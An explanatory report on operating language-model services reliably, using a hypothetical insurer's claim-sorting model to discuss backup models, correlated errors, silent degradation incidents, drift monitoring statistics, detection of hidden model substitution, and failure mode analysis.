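The insurer's prompt might tell the model to send a claim to the general team "if unsure". One model might do this for 1% of claims and another for 10%, so a team used to 100 claims a day would receive 1,000 after the switch. The insurer would need to rewrite the instruction for the second model and update both versions whenever its teams change.

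Small differences in format can stop the service. If the queue software expects a bare code such as "P2" and the second model writes "Team P2 (property)", the software may reject all the model's answers, even if they all name the right team. Models also differ in what they refuse. A claim that describes arson or a violent injury could trigger one provider's safety rules and not another's. If the second model refused 0.5% of claims, 50 a day would reach no team, probably including some of the most serious.

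Two models with the same error rate may make different errors. Both might misroute 200 claims a day, but staff in the motor team may have learned to spot the first model's usual mistakes and redirect those claims. The second model might misroute claims to a team that has never had to check for them.

Tauschek advises testing a backup model with real prompts and checking its output formats, tool use, safety rules, speed, cost and where it processes data. The insurer should also keep its account and capacity with the backup's supplier active. It could always send 5% of its claims to the backup model. This would cost £2.50 a day at half a penny a claim, and would reveal a broken format or an expired password before an outage.

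Some providers sell the same model through several cloud companies, which avoids most of these problems. If the versions match, the insurer can use the same prompt and expect much the same answers. This protects against a fault at one cloud company, but a government order or the model's retirement could remove it from all of them, and every copy would share any weakness in the weights. A less similar backup shares fewer of these risks but takes more work to prepare.

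### Models that make the same mistakes

One might expect a very different backup to at least make different mistakes. If so, the insurer could use it for the kinds of claim its main model handles badly, or run both and have a person check any claim where their results differ.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption for conventional software, that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. After each program had passed an acceptance test of 200 cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs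 failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would have produced, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were also correlated in a smaller experiment in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

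Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. Pairs of accurate models, which a buyer would naturally choose, had the most similar errors. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. The models may have had a common origin that a customer could not have discovered from the product names.

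Part of the link with accuracy may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the official answer to a question is wrong and two good models both give the right one, the method counts this as a shared error. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole result, because nearly all pairs agreed more often than chance, including pairs of weak models. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of those questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

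*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported similar results from a test of models on Colombian legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user would not have known which one to believe. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors and concludes that no method of combining the answers without outside checking would recover the missing accuracy. A simple majority vote cannot establish that conclusion, because it counted weak models equally with strong ones.

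These studies mostly measure how often models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. To know what a second model would catch, the insurer also needs to know how often both are wrong on the same claim. If its two models each misroute 2% of claims, both will be wrong on four claims a day if their errors are independent, but on 100 if half of their errors fall on the same claims. If the models then choose the same wrong team for 60% of those 100 claims, the rate on the first leaderboard, they will agree on 60 misrouted claims a day, and staff will see no disagreement to investigate.

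If the main model goes offline, a backup that makes the same mistakes can still take over and sort claims about as well. Correlated errors matter when the main model is running but performs badly on certain inputs, because the backup may perform badly on them too. This limitation is not unique to AI, since Knight and Leveson's programs also had it. But a programmer can read two conventional programs and find the faults that make them fail together. Programmers usually can't do this with two language models, because the models' mechanisms are opaque.

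The insurer can still measure the overlap from outside. Each model would make only about ten errors on the 500 test claims, which is too few to compare, but the insurer also has records of which team finally handled each past claim. Running 50,000 past claims through a model would cost £250 and produce about 1,000 errors to compare with the other model's. If many of the shared errors are on flood claims, the insurer will know that its second model can cover for an outage but will not be much help after a flood.

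## How can an AI service fail while every monitor shows it working?

A second model helps in an outage because the insurer can tell that the first one has stopped, but silent degradation gives no such signal. The insurer's monitoring tools do not check whether a claim about a burst pipe reached the property team, so every reading can stay normal while the answers get worse and more claims go to the wrong team.

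### Grey failure

Engineers who run large cloud services met this problem before language models were common. Many backup arrangements are built on the assumption that a component either works or stops. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes the cases in between, such as a network switch that randomly loses some of the data passing through it. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and they concluded from experience with its production systems that these grey failures were behind most cloud incidents.

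A system is in grey failure when at least one application that uses it detects that it is unhealthy, but the system's own failure detector reports that it is healthy. For example, a server might have one module that handles requests and another that sends a regular "heartbeat" to show that the server is running. If the first module gets stuck, the heartbeat continues, so the recovery software doesn't act and customers are left waiting.

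| | Users find no problem | Users find a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector finds no problem** | Healthy, or a fault with no visible effect yet | Grey failure |
| **Detector finds a problem** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Recognised failure, such as a crash |

In one type of incident at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, customers' virtual machines (computers simulated in software) had severe network problems. The failure detector received the machines' heartbeats (regular signals that they were running) by a local route that still worked. It did not test the customers' network connection, so no recovery began until a customer complained.

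Redundancy does little against such faults. Network software usually routes data around a switch that has crashed, but not around one that occasionally loses data. Similarly, the insurer's gateway forwards claims to the second model only when the first stops responding, so the backup goes unused during silent degradation.

Grey failures in conventional systems often end in a visible breakdown. A program with a memory leak slows down, then runs out of memory and crashes, and the detector registers the fault. But a model that misroutes 5% of claims is no closer to crashing than one that misroutes 2%, so the errors can continue indefinitely.

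Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several signs of health and approximating what users experience, for example by sending test messages between servers. This suits a network, where software can time messages and count lost ones. But the insurer's users care whether each claim reached the right team, and a person needs about five minutes to check each claim.

### Errors that look like answers

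In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, nine of which called a language model. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automated indicators stayed normal. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person reading the output was the one who eventually noticed about 70% of the failures.

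In one incident, an AI assistant was running a job to collect themes from its owner's notes when a malformed character caused an error. A logging mistake put the error messages where the themes should have been. The model then wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant delivered it as a routine report. The most important fix was a small change that sent error messages to a separate channel.

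Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and considers it specific to systems that generate language. One of the paper's examples weakens that claim, because a script with no model filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded the job as a success. Still, a language model can turn almost any input into a fluent answer. If the insurer's software sent the sorter an error message instead of a claim, the model might well return a valid team code.

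The 70% figure is also weaker than it looks. Wu owned and ran the only system studied, and included only failures that the automated checks had missed, so the checks were bound to look ineffective. But two incidents at Anthropic followed the same pattern.

### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the causes and dates.

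| Fault | When it was active | Models | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; fix released on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Correct the routing |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Reverse the configuration change |
| Compiler fault in token selection | Late August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Reverse the change, then use a more exact method |

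The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long ones. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault much more frequent, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user's later messages tended to go where the first had gone, so some people had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

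The second fault gave high probabilities to tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time) that should have been rare. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an answer to an English question, and obvious syntax errors could appear in code.

The third fault also affected the choice of tokens. After the model scores every possible next token, other software picks from the most probable ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that this software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens highest. The following August, engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. These errors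 depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's evaluations, which are sets of test tasks, missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Their scores were also noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them to a routine change made that day.

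Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for it to investigate. Detailed examples from users then helped engineers isolate the faults, and reports about Opus 3 led them to reverse the token-selection change for that model too. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's status page, indicates that the company opened the incident in early September, so a customer who relied on official notices would not have learned of the problem until about four weeks after the first fault began.

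Customers who used Claude through other cloud companies were largely unaffected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults affected neither service. Buying the same model through a second cloud company can therefore protect against some silent faults as well as outages, if the customer knows when to switch.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test that checks for unexpected characters before each release.

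### Anthropic's product changes in 2026

The next decline affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced it to three changes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, from high to medium. High effort sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. The company's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it accepted that decline. It told users about the change inside the product and restored the higher setting on 7 April after they objected.

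A change to Claude Code on 26 March contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can use it at each step. Engineers wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the conversation cheaper to resume. Instead, the program kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, and users reported that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and employees' own use of the product did not catch the bug. It appeared only in conversations that had been idle, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

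On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

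Anthropic says it was able to find these problems because users sent in reports or posted reproducible examples. At first, however, the company implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports.

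Nobody has established the size of the overall decline. The 3% figure covers one instruction on one evaluation. The head of a security firm told Forbes that the firm had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but that figure combines defects, security problems and task completion at a single customer.

The insurer's sorter uses the API, so it would have been unaffected. But the insurer writes its own prompt, and an employee who added "answer briefly" to save money could cause a similar decline even if the provider changed nothing. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) and to introduce riskier changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

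OpenAI has had similar trouble with Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that complaints increased in autumn 2025 although the team's main product measures showed no immediate sign of a decline. Tibo's team found several small causes rather than one large one, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in under 0.25% of sessions. An improved feedback command helped by letting engineers trace a complaint to the machine that had produced the answer. In September 2026 Tibo announced that OpenAI had removed misconfigured engines that had measurably worsened some answers from its Astra model (Sina, *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置*, 2026).

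### How far opacity was to blame

Anthropic's six problems came mostly from ordinary software and settings around the model, such as routing rules, a compiler, a default setting and a line in a prompt. Engineers dealt with them by correcting code or reverting to an earlier version, without needing to retrain a model or understand what its weights compute.

When a model's workings are opaque, a new fault is hard to detect because the worse answers look like normal variation. A payroll program using last year's tax rates would also respond normally while paying people the wrong amounts, but an accountant could prove it was faulty by recalculating one payslip. One misrouted claim does not show that the insurer's sorter has a new fault, because the sorter misroutes 200 claims a day when it is working as usual. Nobody can trace the claim through the model's weights to find out whether a new fault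 caused the error. A model that is working properly can also answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so detecting a fault requires a statistical analysis of many answers.

A fault is easier to detect when it causes errors that a model would almost never make when working properly. Thai characters in the middle of an English answer point to a fault after one or two examples, and an automatic check can look for them. Slightly clumsy code is weaker evidence, because a model that is working properly sometimes writes it too.

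Other obstacles had little to do with the model and would slow the diagnosis of a fault in any large online service. Several changes overlapped, staff used a different version from customers, and privacy rules restricted what engineers could read. The compiler fault was hard to find even though it lay in conventional code.

Opacity of access also meant that customers could not see which server had answered, and a log that recorded only the model's name would have shown "Sonnet 4" throughout August 2025. They also could not check Anthropic's statement that it never deliberately reduces quality because of demand. Nolan reports widespread speculation in 2026 that the company was short of computing capacity. Anthropic's postmortems are more credible than a bare denial because they give specific technical causes, but the company had an interest in what they concluded. Some providers disclose less.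 *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found 37 suspected changes across 189 points of access to models over four months, and two providers declined to give details when asked.

### What the insurer would lose

Suppose a fault raises the sorter's misrouting rate from 2% to 5%, and the insurer discovers it after 21 days. The number of extra misrouted claims is

10,000 × (0.05 − 0.02) × 21 = 6,300

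The sorter sends 10,500 of the 210,000 claims to the wrong team, instead of the usual 4,200. The uptime report still shows 100%. Claims don't pile up at the sorter, so the insurer stays within its limit of 20,000 waiting claims.

Sorting the 6,300 claims again at five minutes each would take one person 525 hours, or 70 working days. The delay to customers is probably more serious, since a family with a flooded house may wait for days while its claim sits with the motor team. An outage of about 15 hours would hold up the same number of claims, but the insurer would know which ones and could process them as soon as service returned. Misrouted claims are mixed in with 199,500 correctly routed ones, and checking all 210,000 by hand would take 17,500 hours. The receiving teams would send many of the misrouted claims back but might wrongly reject some, and the insurer would have to find and correct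 those decisions later.

A rise to 5% is probably larger than the 2025 routing fault would have caused. Even with 16% of claims on the wrong servers, the model would have had to misroute about 21% of those claims to bring the overall rate to 5%. Anthropic gives no figure for how much worse the model handled misdirected requests. If the error rate on the wrong servers had been 21% from the start, when only 0.8% of requests went there, the insurer would have had about 15 extra misrouted claims a day. Nobody would have noticed, because chance alone typically moves the daily total about 14 above or below 200.

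At a 5% error rate, staff might well notice before any monitoring tool. If ten teams shared the errors equally, each would receive 50 wrong claims a day instead of 20. Staff would still have to tell whoever manages the sorter. Huang and colleagues describe Azure teams blaming one another for faults that nobody could locate, and the insurer's motor team might similarly blame the way customers describe their losses. It would help if each team reported daily how many claims it passed on. Wu also spent half an hour a week reading the assistant's output as an ordinary user would, and kept finding more problems this way than the automated checks did.

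The insurer could set an impact tolerance for wrong answers alongside the one for delay. If the limit were 1,000 extra misrouted claims, this fault would breach it on the fourth day.

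## How can an organisation tell that a model has got worse?

To stay within a limit of 1,000 extra misrouted claims, the insurer would have to notice a rise in errors from 2% to 5% within about three days. The easier measurements give only hints of a problem, and the most dependable one takes a lot of staff time.

### What may have changed

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and right answers, that makes it less accurate. A change in inputs can raise the error rate even if the model handles each kind of claim exactly as before, because

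overall error rate = sum over all kinds of claim of (share of claims × error rate for that kind)

Suppose flood claims are normally 1% of all claims, and the sorter misroutes 12% of them but 1.9% of other claims. The overall error rate is 0.01 × 12% + 0.99 × 1.9%, or 2.0%. If a storm raises the share of flood claims to 30%, the error rate becomes 0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 1.9%, or 4.9%.

A change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, often called concept drift, can happen even when the claims stay the same. If the insurer moves burst pipes from the property team to a new water-damage team, a claim with the same text should now go to a different team. If burst pipes make up 3% of claims and the sorter keeps sending them all to the property team, the error rate again rises to about 5%.

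The provider may also change the model. This is not drift, because the claims and the right answers stay the same. The insurer needs to know which of the three has happened to choose a remedy. It could add flood examples to the prompt if the claims have changed, correct the list of teams if the right answers have changed, or ask the provider for the earlier version if the model has changed.

| Signal | Cost to the insurer | Change in inputs | Change in right answers | Change of model |
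|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime and latency | Almost nothing | Missed | Missed | Occasionally visible |
| Input statistics | A little computing | Visible | Missed | Missed |
| Output statistics | A little computing | Often visible | Missed | Visible if team totals move |
| Canary set | £2.50 a run | Missed | Missed | Visible if the effect is large |
| Checked sample of real claims | Five minutes of staff time a claim | Visible if errors rise enough | Visible if errors rise enough | Visible if errors rise enough |

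### The cheaper signals

The insurer's gateway already records uptime and latency, the time a model takes to respond. A sudden fall in latency might mean that the provider has switched to a smaller model, but it could also mean that its servers are less busy.

To check input statistics, the insurer compares the length, language and vocabulary of this week's claims with those of a normal month. It can do this without knowing where any claim should have gone. A jump in the share of claims that mention flooding would be an obvious warning. Many other shifts are harmless, such as an increase in the length of every claim caused by a new web form.

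Output statistics are usually more informative. If the motor team normally receives 1,000 of the 10,000 daily claims, that number typically varies by about 30 through chance alone (√(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9)). A jump to 1,150 would stand out once the insurer had allowed for weekends and holidays. But if the sorter sent 150 property claims to the motor team and 150 motor claims to the property team, both totals would stay the same.

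A canary set is a fixed set of cases with known answers, run repeatedly to see whether a model still behaves as before. The insurer could use its 500 test claims. It would expect about ten errors in a run if the model had not changed, or 25 if the error rate had risen to 5%. A rise to 2.5% would add only two or three errors, which could easily be due to chance.

Comparing two runs claim by claim gives more information than comparing their totals. Suppose the sorter now gets nine claims wrong that it used to get right, and only one has changed the other way. If the model had not changed, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this bad would occur about 1% of the time. The comparison also shows which claims the sorter now gets wrong. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research on changes from right to wrong, called "negative flips", which can occur even when a new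 version is better on average.

Running the same 500 claims ten times can't replace a larger set, because it would show only how consistently the sorter handles those claims, not how it handles kinds of claim that the set leaves out. The test can also miss a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests in August 2025, so a run of 500 at that time would have included about four affected requests. And if nobody updates the test's expected answers after the insurer reorganises its teams, the sorter will pass while misrouting real claims.

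Cost limits how often an organisation can run a large set of tests. DailyBench, a project described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

### Checking real decisions

Only a check of real claims measures what the insurer cares about, but the right answers often arrive late. The motor team may take days to return a misrouted claim, and if it wrongly rejects the claim instead, the error may never appear in the records. An investigation may take months to show that a fraud model cleared a dishonest claim, and a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes researchers who describe right answers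 after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

The insurer can avoid the wait by having someone sort a random sample again, preferably without seeing the model's answers. This requires a person who still knows how to sort. The sample has to be random because complaints and returned claims include only the errors that somebody noticed.

The number of claims to check depends on how small a rise the insurer wants to detect. If p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ the higher one, the sample size is approximately

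n = [z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z_α is 1.645, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate is still 2%. The test is one-sided, so it looks only for a rise. The other constant, z_β, is 0.842, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate, known as 80% power. For a rise from 2% to 5%,

n = (1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.218)² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 190

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Claims to check | Staff time |
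|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 16 hours |
| 4% | 390 | 33 hours |
| 3% | 1,400 | 117 hours |
| 2.5% | 5,200 | 433 hours |

Small declines in a model's accuracy take a lot of staff time to detect. If the share of misrouted claims rises to 2.5%, the insurer misroutes 50 more claims a day, and these extra errors reach its limit of 1,000 after 20 days. Checking 5,200 claims in that time would take about three full-time staff.

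The formula approximates the distribution of the number of errors with a bell curve, which is rough when a sample of 190 normally contains only about four. By exact calculation, an alarm at eight errors would have 74% power, not 80%. Checking 230 claims, with an alarm at nine errors, would meet both targets. The calculation also assumes that the insurer knows its normal error rate precisely and that its checkers make no mistakes.

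Repeating the test daily with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one in the first fortnight is just over 50%. If real faults occur once or twice a year, most alarms will be false, and staff may stop investigating them. Reducing false alarms to one a year would require checking about 360 claims a day, which is 30 hours of work.

Checking 63 claims a day and running the test on each three-day batch would take less time, about five hours a day, and produce around six false alarms a year. A fault that began at the start of a batch would have caused 900 extra errors by the time of the test, just within the limit. A fault that began halfway through would be harder to detect, because the batch would include days before the fault.

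A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids fixed batches by keeping a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's errors − allowance)

With 63 claims a day, the insurer would expect 1.3 errors a day normally and 3.2 after the fault, so it might set the allowance at two. The total would usually stay near zero before the fault and climb by about one a day after it. To choose the alarm level, the insurer would simulate how often the total would reach it by chance alone.

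### Has the provider changed the model?

The simplest evidence would be the provider's record of changes to the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored the public documentation of nine providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way to keep using one fixed version. Only two published a central list showing which version each general model name currently pointed to. DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name. No provider published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in its safety evaluations. Providers may tell large customers more under contract, and the insurer should at least request a dated version.

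Researchers have also developed tests that use only a model's answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared two collections of answers to the same prompts, one from the service under test and one from a trusted copy of the model. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which their text matched, and then calculated

distance = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

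If both collections come from the same model, answers from A should resemble those from B as closely as they resemble other answers from A, so the distance should be near zero. Shuffling the answers between the collections many times shows how large a distance chance could produce.

Gao and colleagues first used the test to look for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in text, and for quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save money. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies in the study, and its services all passed. The paper discloses this connection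 and states that no company saw the results before publication.

A model can change without getting worse. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. An insurer that detected a change would still have to run its own test claims to find out whether the model had become worse at sorting them.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined providers that might deliberately hide a model substitution. Programs they trained to distinguish a quantised model's text from the original's did no better than chance. Asking a model its name revealed at most its family and developer. The test from *Model Equality Testing* detected quantisation of a smaller Llama model less than 20% of the time. With a larger Llama model, the test did no better than chance when only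 a fifth of the answers came from the substitute. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Some services return the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens, which give much more information about the model than the text does. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to commercial services every hour and tracked these probabilities. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing and $332 for a canary set of 100 multiple-choice questions. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

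*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its answers alone. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, either may appear. Even a slight change in the model's weights can break the tie, so that only one of them appears. The researchers looked for such prompts by sending short inputs three times each and keeping those that produced different answers.

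They then monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for one Mistral model to another. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of 52 cents a year per service, although they had picked inexpensive services. They found usable prompts on at most 78% of the services they searched, and the method fails when a service hides the first token of the model's reasoning.

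Customers that buy through a reseller may want to check whether it has supplied a cheaper model than the one they paid for. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using five prompts that ask a model to choose from a list, such as numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so 50 answers to each prompt can be used to identify the model. The researchers tested 16 models. For the four whose costs they analysed, 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

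The fingerprint also depends on a model's settings. When Miao and colleagues told a DeepSeek model to answer in lower case or in a particular data format, the test wrongly reported a substitution at least 99% of the time. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, used model equality testing and warned that passing this test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the result covers only the sampled prompts.

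If the provider keeps a model's weights private, the insurer has no trusted copy of it. The insurer could save a fingerprint in March and compare later answers with it, but this would not prove that the March model was the one it had paid for. It should also check its contract before running any test, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking, or restricted competitive use in ways that could discourage outside evaluation.

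A provider could make most of this investigation unnecessary by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can prove which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a server's total output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once. But the provider has to agree to offer it, and the proof would reduce only opacity of access, not opacity of mechanism.

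### What practitioners say is missing

NIST's AI 800-4 draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It gives a total of more than 250 workshop participants, although its attendance figures for the three events add up to 216. Rao and colleagues sorted the participants' comments and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
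- Operations: whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- Human factors: whether its outputs are of high quality and people can understand how it behaves.
- Security: whether it is open to attack or misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and internal rules.
- Large-scale impacts: whether it has wider effects on people's wellbeing.

The claims sorter's error rate belongs under functionality. In that category, practitioners seemed more troubled by how to measure than by what to measure. They said they lacked trusted guidelines, performance baselines, thresholds for action and good sets of correct answers. The report documents these gaps but gives no sample sizes or alarm levels. Its evidence is largely opinion, which is reasonable for a list of obstacles but cannot show how common each one is.

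The information needed to tell whether a model has got worse is hard to access because developers, hosts and user organisations each hold only part of it. Only the insurer's provider knows which server and model version handled a claim, and only the insurer knows which team should have received it. Sharing records would help both, but privacy law or promises to customers may prevent it.

Logs are often scattered too. A claim may leave records in the insurer's web form, its gateway, the provider's systems and the queue software. If these records don't share a claim number, staff may not be able to trace a misrouted claim to the request that caused it. The insurer can fix much of this itself by attaching the same number to the claim at every step.

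## Why is it hard to list a model's failure modes in advance?

Monitoring reveals a fault only after the sorter has begun to misroute claims. Engineers also try to work out beforehand how most critical equipment could fail, so they can prevent some failures and prepare for others. Their two standard methods for doing this work well on the software around a language model, but much less well on the model itself.

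### How the methods work on a payment system

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways each part of a system can fail, along with each failure's effects, causes, means of detection and controls. Suppose a payment system includes a program that should debit each payer's account once. It could fail by debiting nobody, the wrong person or the wrong amount, or by debiting someone twice. A double debit might happen when a confirmation arrives late and the program repeats the request. The team could prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, so that the program ignores repeats.

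Teams usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to rank the failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) calls this mathematically flawed, because the scores only put failures in order and a severity of 8 is not twice a severity of 4. A minor but frequent failure scored 3 × 8 × 8 and a serious but rarer one scored 8 × 3 × 8 both come to 192, though few organisations would consider them equally important.

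A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Here, payments stop if the program fails or if both storage units fail at once. *An introduction to fault tree analysis* calls the smallest such combinations minimal cut sets. If the program is down 0.1% of the time and each storage unit 1%, and they fail independently, then

share of time payments are stopped ≈ 0.001 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0011, or 0.11%

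If a tenth of the storage units' downtime had a common cause, the figure would nearly double, to 0.21%.

On 27 February 2025, the European Central Bank's (ECB) T2 system, which settles large payments in euros, was unavailable for about ten hours because a storage component and its backup mechanism had failed simultaneously. The vendor considered this unprecedented, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. Technicians first suspected the database, and checking it delayed the switch to the secondary site. But they found and replaced the faulty component. Others could trace the effects, including blocked welfare payments to more than 15,000 Greeks, according to TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025).

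Conventional analysis can miss failure modes too, but European financial regulators expect firms to find the cause of a failure afterwards. The three European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) explains that a firm must file a final report on each major incident once it has completed its root-cause analysis.

### The same table for the claims sorter

The insurer can fill in part of an FMEA table for its sorter. If the insurer has ten teams, a claim meant for one team could go to any of the other nine, so there are 90 ways to misroute a claim. The model could also return an invalid code or no answer. This list of wrong outputs is short and practically complete, but the insurer cannot list the claims that will produce them.

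| | Double debit | Misrouted burst-pipe claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Debit the payer once | Send the claim to the property team |
| Failure | Debits the payer twice | Sends the claim to the motor team |
| Effect | The customer is out of pocket | The claim waits with the wrong team |
| Cause | The program repeats a request without checking whether the original worked | Something in the weights and the wording of the claim |
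| Other cases affected | Every payment with a late confirmation | Unknown without testing |
| Detection | Compare debits with payment orders | A person reads the claim |
| Repair | Add a check to the program | Change the prompt or the model, then test again |

Engineers found the payment program's failures by asking how the program could depart from its specification. The insurer has only a partial specification of correct sorting, consisting of the prompt's instructions and past claims with known answers. These may not settle whether the motor team or the property team should handle a claim about a car that a flood has washed into a customer's kitchen. If the insurer could write down the right team for every possible claim, it could have programmed those rules and would have little need for a model.

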